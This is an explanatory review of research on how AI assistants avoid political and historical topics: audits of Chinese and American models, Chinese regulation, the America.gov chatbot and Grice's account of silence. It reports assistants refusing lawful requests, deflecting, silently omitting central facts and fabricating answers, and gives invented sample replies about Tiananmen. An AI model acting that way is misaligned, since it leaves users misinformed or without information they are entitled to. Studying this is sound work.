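# How AI assistants' avoidance of political and historical topics affects what users believe

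## What does it mean for an assistant to avoid a topic?

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions using a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. People ask assistants about politics and history, as they once asked search engines or encyclopaedias, but assistants avoid some of these topics. Topic avoidance means any reply that withholds an answer the model could have given, whether by refusing, deflecting or leaving out information.

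A user who gets that reply may conclude that nobody knows the answer or that somebody is hiding it, or may not notice that anything is missing. Few experiments have tested which of these happens with AI assistants. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from audits of what models avoid, studies of how people react to refusals, and much older research on silence, censorship and the news.

Many of the audits concern Chinese models, because Chinese law restricts their output on political subjects. American models also avoid some topics. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a Meta Oversight Board study in which Anthropic's assistant Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or Charles III but declined to write one about the king of Thailand or the leader of China.

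### The same question, answered and avoided

"What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" is a useful test question because the core of the answer is not in doubt. The Chinese government deployed military forces against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) includes that statement among 31 politically sensitive facts for testing models, checked against the BBC, Reuters and academic sources. Every reply in the table below is invented.

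| Form | What it is | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The assistant gives the central facts | "The Chinese government sent troops against civilian protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the troops killed many of them. The number of dead is still uncertain." |
| Open refusal | The assistant states that it will not or cannot answer | "I don't answer questions about this event, because the rules for this service forbid it. An encyclopaedia or a news archive will have an account." |
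| Unexplained refusal | An open refusal with no reason, or with one that is not the real reason | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Deflection | The reply moves to another subject or answers a different question | "Beijing has a long and rich history. Would you like some ideas for visiting the old city?" |
| Hidden omission | The reply looks complete but leaves out a central fact | "Students had gathered in Tiananmen Square that spring to call for reform. The demonstrations came to an end in early June." |
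| False balance | The reply presents a well-established claim and a weak rival as if they had similar support | "Some people say that soldiers killed protesters. Others say that nothing of the kind happened. Both sides feel strongly, and it is hard to know." |

Silent avoidance covers hidden omissions, deflections and unexplained refusals. The user either isn't told that the assistant avoided something or isn't told the true reason. False balance is a borderline case, because the assistant mentions the killing but doesn't say that the evidence supports one of the two accounts over the other.

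In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. R1 apologised that it could not answer and described itself as "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". This hints at a reason for refusing, but the user has to guess what harm an answer would do. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that set off R1's avoidance, and only 2.7 per cent of them drew a refusal. The rest drew a stock statement favourable to China. For instance, R1 responded to a question about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement by declaring that Taiwan has always belonged to China. This counts as deflection because it answers a different question.

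*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) gives an example of hidden omission. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the country's system for blocking foreign websites, and wrote about lawful management of the internet instead. The paper also reports two patterns that fit the table less well. One model disputed the premise of a question, claiming that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another gave a made-up answer, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist with a role in nuclear weapons technology.

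Researchers disagree about whether to count that last kind. Pan and Xu treat a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship, since it makes the correct information harder to obtain. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, exclude fabrications from their count of refusals because they think a company is unlikely to make its model invent facts on purpose. Their rule seems safer for judging a single reply, since avoidance requires that the model could have answered, and one absurd biography cannot show that it could.

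The vocabulary varies as well. Noels and colleagues call refusals "hard censorship" and omissions "soft censorship", but they use "censorship" loosely because an outsider usually cannot tell whether anyone intended the result. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) covers only explicit refusals and leaves out selective framing. An audit that counts only refusals will accept a fluent answer as good even if it omits something. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, give the example of a model that describes the "Tank Man" photograph, of a man standing in front of a column of tanks in 1989, as a military parade. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, they found that refusals fell while replies in line with the government's account became more common, so a count of refusals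 alone would have shown an improvement. The four models also differ in size, and the newest in architecture, so a change of policy is not the only possible cause. Yang and colleagues argue that the shift removes the signal that lets users recognise something is missing. That is plausible, but they tested models and not users.

### How avoidance gets into an assistant

A model first learns from a large body of text, and it can only learn what is there. Pan and Xu point out that decades of online censorship have removed much of the Chinese-language text on, for example, collective protest. Governments also add text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent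 of the total, and in up to 24 per cent of documents that mention political leaders and institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who dropped those sites would leave most of the material in.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues gave an existing model, Llama 2, further training on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese-language answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, while the retrained one rejected the idea and cited the "people's democracy". Such text can have this effect even if nobody meant to influence an AI system, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been unintentional. A model with a gap in its knowledge is not strictly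 avoiding a topic, because it has no answer to withhold, but users cannot easily tell the difference.

The next stage is training on preferred replies, which El Touny (2026) describes in *Silenced by Design*. Developers show the model example prompts with ideal responses. Then people, or other models, rank pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the model shifts towards whatever ranks higher. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a frank account of a politically risky event, the model learns to refuse. Chinese rules from 2023 directly affect this stage. They require companies to prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models, and to pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Pan and Xu think these rules probably explain part of what they observed, though their comparison cannot prove it.

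An easier way to make an assistant avoid a topic is to give it written instructions. The company that runs the assistant usually places a text called a system prompt before every conversation, where the user does not see it. One sentence there can put a subject off limits, and the company can add or delete that sentence in an afternoon.

The last method is filtering, in which a separate program checks the user's message or the model's reply. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's official app has filters on its servers that interrupt or overwrite replies about the 1989 protests or the status of Taiwan. Such filters affect only the company's own service, whereas what a model learned in training stays with it wherever it runs, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 avoided the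 same subjects when they ran a downloaded copy.

The wording of a refusal gives some clue to its origin. Noels and colleagues assume that an error message, or an identical sentence in reply to many different prompts, comes from a filter, and that a refusal in fresh wording comes from training. These guesses are reasonable, but outsiders have no good way to check them on a closed model, whose inner workings the company keeps private.

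The American government's chatbot showed how little an outsider can work out about an assistant's refusals. America.gov opened on 29 September 2026 and at first contradicted President Trump on several points, including who won the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The site now replied that it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted. When Lotz asked about the election the next morning for *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), the chatbot replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." An election result is not commentary, so the stated reason does not fit the question. A colleague in Arkansas was still told that Biden had won,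 and by the time the article appeared Lotz was getting that answer too. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot went on correcting Trump about inflation on the day of those refusals.

The headline on Weissert's report attributed the change to the White House. Experts who spoke to Lotz were less sure. The question might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so its response varies by chance. The site also runs on two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may handle such questions differently, and it stores some answers for up to two hours. Another possibility is that someone shaped the guardrails to suit the president. When Lotz asked the chatbot about its instructions, it replied that it could not share them.

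### What a user might conclude

Someone who asks about 4 June 1989 and gets no proper answer could come away with any of these ideas:

- Nobody really knows what happened.
- People disagree about what happened, and the matter is open.
- Nothing much happened, and the story of a massacre is false.
- The subject is dangerous or improper, and she should not have asked.
- The assistant is not very good.
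- Someone with power wants the information hidden. This is the censorship inference.

Which of these inferences are reasonable is a separate question that depends on what the user thinks the assistant knows and wants.

Some of these beliefs are about what happened in Beijing in 1989: that nobody knows, that the question is open, or that the story is false. The belief that the assistant is incompetent is only about the product. The inference of censorship starts as a belief about the company or a government behind it, but it can easily lead to beliefs about the event, since a person who thinks someone is hiding something will usually think there is something to hide.

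When El Touny asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot to summarise an article and a report about Israel's use of AI in the war in Gaza, it refused, citing "blocked content" without indicating who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. El Touny wrote that Copilot's refusal "felt less like protection and more like censorship". This is a well-documented case of a user inferring censorship, but it is one person's judgement of Copilot and doesn't show whether the refusal changed El Touny's view of the war.

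Most studies measure whether people trust the assistant, like it or find it biased, but not what they now believe about the subject they raised. A trust survey can therefore favor a conversation that leaves the user misinformed. A user who asks about Tiananmen Square and gets a curt refusal may think less of the assistant without changing her beliefs about what happened there. Another user, told smoothly that the demonstrations simply came to an end, may rate the assistant highly and never learn that anyone died.

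### Why outsiders rarely see a refusal

Censorship of social media leaves traces. A post has an author and a date, other people may have read or copied it, and anyone who kept the link can later see that it is gone. Naseh and colleagues could draw on 1,965 articles that the website China Digital Times had saved after their removal from the Chinese internet. They had no such archive of refusals, so they had to produce their own. They asked R1 questions written by another model or taken from Twitter and Reddit, and kept the ones it did not answer properly.

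Liu and colleagues point out that deleted posts can be found and counted, while only the user who receives a refusal sees it. They add that a platform's restrictions apply to existing posts, whereas an assistant's apply to requests, which people can phrase in endless ways. The same request may also get different treatment from one attempt to the next, so a screenshot of one refusal doesn't show how often the assistant refuses. For this reason, Pan and Xu put each of their 145 questions to each model in 100 separate conversations.

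When an omission is hidden, even the user cannot tell that something is missing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for omissions by comparing the reasoning that some models display with the answers that follow. This comparison is impossible for the R1 replies that Naseh and colleagues classed as censored, because they came with no reasoning. Noels and colleagues instead asked many models about the same political figures. When a large enough share of the replies mentioned a fact, such as an accusation of genocide, they counted its absence from any other reply as an omission. This method cannot detect an omission that all the models share.

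## Which political and historical topics do assistants avoid, and how does this differ by country?

Because refusals are otherwise invisible, auditors send the same questions to many models and count how often each one refuses. Their clearest finding is that models from Chinese companies avoid Chinese politics far more than the politics of other countries. Russian models seem to do something similar for Russia, though there is less evidence. American models answer most factual questions about politics, but several refuse to help users mock or protest against a ruler whose country punishes such criticism.

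All of this evidence is about models, not users. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a refusal rate from 2023 or 2025 may describe a product that few people still use.

### What Chinese rules require

Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4, as Pan and Xu summarise it, requires AI to uphold "core socialist values". It also forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must, before launch, pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed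 that filing. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

Article 4 does not specify whether a model may explain who a particular dissident is, so the company has to work that out. Liu and colleagues expect it to refuse too much, because answering a forbidden question can bring a penalty, while refusing a harmless one has much milder consequences for the company.

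The regulator's teams audited models with a focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries, according to a Carnegie Endowment report quoted by Pan and Xu. From April to July 2025 the regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. By its own account, the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and companies such as 360 improved the accuracy with which they block political and pornographic content. Official pressure therefore affects both the training data and the filters. An "appropriate" response need not be a refusal, which may be one reason Yang and colleagues found newer Qwen models refusing less and repeating the government's account more.

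### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu's audit is the most useful one for factual questions because it uses questions a curious person might ask, such as who somebody was. They drew their 145 questions from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015. The resulting refusal rates apply to some of the most heavily policed subjects in Chinese politics, so they are a poor guide to how often a model refuses political questions in general.

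Nine models took the test. BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot represented China in 2023, and DeepSeek in 2025. The other five all belonged to two American families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT, and only GPT-4o dated from 2025. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. (Oddly, the 2.8 belongs to a version of Llama 2 labelled "uncensored".)

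These counts probably miss some avoidance. Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" and set a limit of 100 characters, so they would not have counted a long, polite deflection. They also found that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after excluding refusals. BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 characters. Short answers don't necessarily omit anything important, but they have less room for facts.

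Their third measure was the share of answers that were "completely inaccurate", meaning that the reply lacked the key components of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Pan and Xu sort the failures into refutation, which disputes the premise of the question, as in the answer about Wei Jingsheng; avoidance, which leaves out the key information, as in the answer without the Great Firewall; and fabrication, as in the Japanese Liu Xiaobo. (Their "avoidance" is narrower than topic avoidance and amounts to a hidden omission.)

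Inaccuracy separates the Chinese models from the American ones much less clearly than refusal does. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, but two of the four Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, scored 8.3 per cent, within the 6 to 10 per cent range of the American models tested. Pan and Xu also accept that some of the inaccurate answers may be ordinary errors by a model trained on little text about the subject.

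The difference in refusals could have causes other than censorship. Chinese models learn from different text, serve different customers and may have been built with weaker technology. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations in two ways.

The researchers also asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in English. If gaps in Chinese-language training text fully explained the refusals, the language of the question should matter a great deal. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but switching languages changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from an American model to a Chinese one. The researchers separately examined 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, for which the Chinese search engine Baidu returns information. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed.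 If the Chinese models were simply less capable, or avoided politics in general, they should have had trouble with these questions too.

Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused least of the four Chinese models. This is another hint that regulation increases refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain the result. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation still seems the most likely main cause, because the refusals closely follow what the state suppresses. The study cannot show how much of the effect comes from the 2023 rules and how much from decades of older censorship.

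Some refusals had no obvious connection to politics. For example, DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They guess that the cause was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist who got that reply would be unlikely to work out the reason.

### The same request in Lisbon and in Qingdao

All 145 of those questions concerned China, so the audit cannot show whether Chinese models are cautious about politics everywhere. Liu and colleagues (September 2026) addressed this by changing only the place in each request. In one example, an ordinary citizen wants help with a peaceful and lawful protest about the government's choice of protest zones. Only the cities and the name of the government change between versions. The cities are Zhengzhou and Qingdao in one version, Lisbon and Porto in another, and the fictional Ashland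 and Westbrook in a third.

The 216 political requests of this sort covered 18 policy topics, from pensions to voter identification. The table shows the share that each Chinese model refused in English.

| Model | Company | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 84.7% | 11.1% |
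| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 70.8% | 12.5% |

On average, the four models refused 28.5 per cent of requests about fictional places, close to the 24 per cent for foreign democracies, so mentioning a city does not by itself trigger a refusal. Kimi gave a detailed framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. Its Canadian answer shows that it was able to help with the Chinese petitions, so the refusals are strong evidence of topic avoidance.

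Half the requests asked for help organising other people, and half for help with something the user would do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of the organising requests and 32.6 per cent of the solitary ones. Even when the user wanted to support the government, they refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise a show of support, against 23.6 per cent of requests to express support alone. Liu and colleagues connect this difference with 2013 research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

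The models' refusals only partly match the pattern in the older research. DeepSeek treated requests that involved organising people almost the same as those that didn't, so the average difference between the two comes mostly from Doubao and Qwen. The models also refused 42 per cent of requests to express opposition without organising anybody, which is more than the older research would predict.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell an opinion piece from a rally by asking them, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising about 95 per cent of the time, so inability to tell the difference is a poor explanation for these three models' refusals. Doubao refused even to classify 61 of the 72 requests about organising in China, though it classified nearly everything else.

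The four American models in the study (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) also differed by country, refusing 22.9 per cent of requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies. This effect is much smaller than in the Chinese models, but it is hard to attribute to Chinese law.

Liu and colleagues compared how Chinese and American models responded to 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as manipulating an election or censoring the press, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and 100 per cent of the non-political ones, while the American models refused 64.7 and 94.3 per cent. The gap between the countries was about 18 percentage points larger for political requests, which looks like evidence of Chinese political censorship.

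The 18-point difference is not very good evidence, because it comes almost entirely from two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without them, the difference is minus 0.9 points. GPT-5.5, another American model, refused 89.7 per cent of the political requests, more than DeepSeek or Qwen. There are also only 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of those produce a difference at least as large. The list also includes requests that many people would want a model to refuse, such as helping to rig an election, so a high refusal rate on it is not a sign that a model keeps political knowledge from its users.

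Liu and colleagues asked the models for help with political activity, not for facts. Their figures show which of these requests the models refuse, but someone who only asks DeepSeek about pension policy in Chengdu should not expect it to refuse 90% of the time.

### Which rulers will a model criticise?

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examines whether laws against criticising rulers affect what models write for people in other countries. The Board, a group of experts who review Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. One of the models was Meta's, but the Board states that Meta had no part in the research.

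The Board chose five places whose governments actively punish criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five whose governments do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked the models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, including a named leader and the government as a whole. It made each request five times, from Australia, where such flyers are legal. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of requests about the permissive ones.

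That average also combines very different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 per cent of requests about restrictive places and 16 per cent of those about permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro went from 1 per cent to 30, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0 to 30. GPT-5.2 refused the two groups at almost the same rate, 23 and 24 per cent, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. "American models" is therefore not a very helpful category here, and even knowing the company is not enough to predict a model's refusals, since the two Google models behaved so differently.

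The results for named people are starker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated Xi Jinping and Donald Trump differently in all five attempts at each flyer, and it also refused every flyer about the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. Although Taiwan protects political speech, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwanese targets, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places combined. The Board doesn't know why. Taiwan's association with China in the training text might explain this, but nobody has tested that explanation.

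Most models refused requests for flyers more readily than requests for limericks, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that organising is more sensitive than opinion. Some replies mentioned the user's safety or local law, but a model's stated reason for refusing is not reliable evidence of the real one.

The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The models refused 41 per cent of the time for both restrictive and permissive places. When they did answer, how favourable they were sometimes depended heavily on the country. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers 84 per cent of the time for Chinese targets and 2 per cent of the time for Turkish ones, so it did not favour governments in general.

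Across all the models, answers were more likely to advise against protest in restrictive places than in permissive ones. Of the 232 replies advising against protest in restrictive places, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places. Some apparent deference to autocrats may therefore result from training that discourages models from putting users in danger.

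The Board asked models to write flyers and limericks rather than answer factual questions, so its main figures are limited evidence of how they handle facts. A model that refuses to write a limerick about the king of Thailand may still give an accurate account of his reign. The Board's classifiers also counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal. This is sensible for a test of free expression, but it means the refusal figures include deflections. The Board queried the underlying models with the hosting companies' extra filters switched off, so the results don't describe any particular chatbot.

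### Russian models and the language of the question

Noels and colleagues cover far more countries, and they did ask for information, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a name. They asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 replies were refusals. The paper appeared in April 2025, and several of the models it tested date from the second half of 2024.

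The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and they refused very often when the question was in Russian. They often used identical stock messages, which suggests a filter. Some refusals were fairly casual. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many sites had information on the subject and offered a link to a search page. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen likewise refused more questions about people born in China than about people from other regions.

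The language in which a model refused most often did not always match its country of origin. Mistral, a French model, refused most in Arabic, as did DeepSeek and Qwen. Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese. Noels and colleagues note that in some replies counted as refusals, the model said it did not know the person, so a few of these differences may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge.

Counting only refusals can understate how much an assistant avoids. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often left out things that most other models mentioned. The evidence for this is slight, though. Noels and colleagues counted an omission only when at least 80 per cent of the models agreed on a point, and for crimes, the models agreed that much about just nine of the 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan also tended to give short answers, which leave out more on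 any subject.

Liu and colleagues also ran their requests in Chinese. The difference in Chinese models' refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad fell from about 62 percentage points in English to about 18 in Chinese, partly because the models deflected more often. Redirections to official channels and heavily qualified replies made up 23 per cent of answers to the political requests in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting those replies as avoidance raises the difference in Chinese to about 32 points, still well below the English figure.

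These models are therefore more likely to refuse openly in English and more likely to give a reply that only appears helpful in Chinese. An auditor who works only in English, or who counts only refusals, will miss those replies.

### Why DeepSeek's refusal rate runs from 2 to 90 per cent

DeepSeek has been audited more than any other model in this literature, and the audits' figures look very inconsistent. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages. DeepSeek refused to repeat about 31 per cent of the pages on topics sensitive in China, and the rate was almost the same in English and Chinese.

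| Audit | When tested | What DeepSeek had to do | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* | February and March 2025 | Comment in Chinese on 646 topics from censored articles | 2%, with a further 11% off topic |
| Pan and Xu | 2025 | Answer 145 questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | about 36% |
| Dai and colleagues | July to September 2025 | Repeat Wikipedia pages on sensitive Chinese topics | about 31% |
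| Oversight Board | March 2026 | Write flyers and limericks about rulers in five restrictive places | 30% (R1), 35% (V3) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Help with lawful political activity in China, in English | 90% |

Different versions of the model explain some of this spread, but differences in the task probably explain more. A model can give a bland reply more easily when asked to comment on a social issue than when asked to organise a protest. The results also depend on what counts as avoidance. The 2 per cent in *Information Suppression* covers only the 12 topics that produced error messages or blank replies. For a further 72 topics, the visible reasoning mentioned the subject but the final answer contained none of the words in the question. This second group could include polite refusals.

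*Information Suppression* is also the best guide to which subjects DeepSeek-R1 avoided. R1 most often avoided questions about legal institutions and law enforcement, politics and ideology, and historical issues. It avoided no questions about the environment or technology, even though Chinese censors had removed articles on those topics. It gave off-topic answers more often to questions about particular events than to questions about general themes. A user could therefore have discussed a broad problem with R1 and then received an irrelevant reply when asking about a specific case.

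Naseh and colleagues found that harmful prompts could inflate such figures. Before building their own collection, they tried 1,156 existing prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many triggered R1's censorship, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 per cent of them, because a large share asked for something harmful. Testing R1 alone would have led them to mistake ordinary safety refusals for political censorship. They therefore discarded any prompt that one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe.

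Most of these audits used programming interfaces, which connect a researcher's software directly to the model. People who use an app may face more restrictions. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the web versions of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. They entered 80 sensitive queries in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and recorded the traffic between browser and server. The services could block a conversation when the user sent the question, during a web search or while sending the answer.

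The service blocked questions very consistently across repeated attempts, but it blocked answers much less consistently. Sometimes a nearly complete answer reached the user's computer before the service withdrew it. Some users saw text appear and then be replaced by an error message, which itself affected what they concluded. Pan and Xu observed harsher behavior in Ernie Bot, which suggested changing the subject and then erased the whole conversation from the user's history. Tests run through a programming interface would not detect this behavior.

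### What American models avoid, and how it changes

American companies face no rule like Article 4, and their models' avoidance is harder to summarize. One common form is a reluctance to give political opinions. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were the most reluctant to answer yes or no about a leader, regardless of the leader's country, while Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick almost never refused. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Declining to say whether the president of Turkey has done a good job is different from hiding a fact, and many users may think it appropriate.

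Gemini has declined more than requests for opinions. When Noels and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with Google's default safety filters, it refused more often than any other Western model they tested, and most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. The measured rate may be somewhat too high, because the automatic evaluator counted it as a refusal when Gemini replied that Michael Collins could be an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut. The Oversight Board also cites press tests from March 2025 that found Google was still limiting Gemini's answers to political questions.

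As of March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick the Board requested but did not give its opinions. These results don't show whether it would answer a plain question about an election. Neither do the refusals on America.gov, because the site runs only partly on Gemini and the site's own instructions may have caused them.

During the summer of 2025, Dai and colleagues asked OpenAI's models about every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Most of the issues came from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. From July to September, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. On the topics sensitive in China, GPT-4.1 refused 4.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 0.4 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 refused most often on pages about American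 politicians, first Joe Biden, then Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

Copying out an encyclopaedia page is an unusual task, so a refusal to do it is weak evidence that a model would refuse a question on the subject. GPT-5 sometimes declined to repeat a page but offered a neutral summary, which would satisfy most people. About 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. One of these was for an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet GPT-4.1 reproduced articles longer than that one more than 380 times across the repeated rounds.

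The same project tested OpenAI's separate moderation filter, which checks text for harmful content. It flagged 2.4 per cent of the pages, 81.5 per cent of them for violence. The flagged pages included an account of human rights violations in Turkmenistan and a biographical passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The filter flagged topics that are sensitive in China more often than any other category. Massacres, purges and famines are violent, so a filter that reacts to any mention of violence will flag a good deal of political history, presumably without OpenAI intending to protect the Chinese government.

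Refusal rates also rose and fell without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, during heavy news coverage of the war in Gaza. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from 0 to 20 per cent, as Texas legislators were passing a bill that lets people sue suppliers of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to these events, but call this speculation. The samples were small, with at most about ten pages per topic, and GPT-5's increase for abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

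The researchers repeated some of the requests 100 times each with GPT-4.1 to see whether chance could explain the change. The model openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. Chance therefore does not explain the model's tendency to refuse these pages, but a single attempt could easily have missed it.

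The two companies differ as sharply in this instability as in their refusal rates. Over the whole period, there were 173 cases in which GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused the same page, and 62 for GPT-5. DeepSeek had seven such cases in English and three in Chinese. Two users of GPT-4.1 might therefore have come away with different ideas of whether it avoided a subject, while two people who ask DeepSeek about the same forbidden subject will probably both be refused and can tell each other so.

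## What can a listener reasonably conclude from silence?

Silence is informative when the speaker would probably have spoken if the facts had been different. Philosophers, historians and economists have worked out versions of this idea for human speakers. An assistant that avoids a topic meets only some of their conditions, and which ones it meets depends on how it avoids the topic.

### Saying less than the listener needs

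In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice argued that people in conversation normally cooperate. They give as much information as the conversation requires, say only what they believe and have evidence for, keep to the point and try to be clear. If a speaker seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for an explanation in which the speaker is still cooperating. What the listener has to assume for that explanation to work is what the speaker has implied, which Grice called a conversational implicature.

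In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France. The first wants to visit a friend and asks where the friend lives. The second replies, "Somewhere in the South of France," knowing that the first person needs more than this. The natural explanation is that the second person doesn't know the town and could only guess, so Grice concludes that the vague answer implies ignorance.

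Grice also listed ways a speaker can fail to follow a maxim, and several resemble the ways an assistant avoids a topic. One is to break a maxim quietly, which is liable to mislead. An assistant does this when it leaves something out without saying so. A user who asks a direct question about the demonstrations of 1989 and reads that they "came to an end in early June" has received what looks like a direct answer, so she will assume it contains the facts that matter.

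A speaker may also opt out, for instance by saying that his lips are sealed. An AI assistant does the same when it openly refuses to discuss a topic. Implicatures depend on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, so once he opts out, the listener can no longer assume that he meant to convey something by leaving a fact out. If the holiday planner had said that he couldn't discuss the friend's address, nobody would have concluded that he didn't know it.

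Deflection is closer to Grice's story of a tea party. One guest calls an absent woman an old bag, and after an appalled silence another says how delightful the summer weather has been. The change of subject is so blatant that everyone takes it to mean the first remark should not be discussed. Someone who asks about Tiananmen Square and receives sightseeing tips might likewise gather that her question was improper, or she might think the assistant misunderstood her. Grice accepted that several explanations may fit equally well, and that the implicature is then an open list of them.

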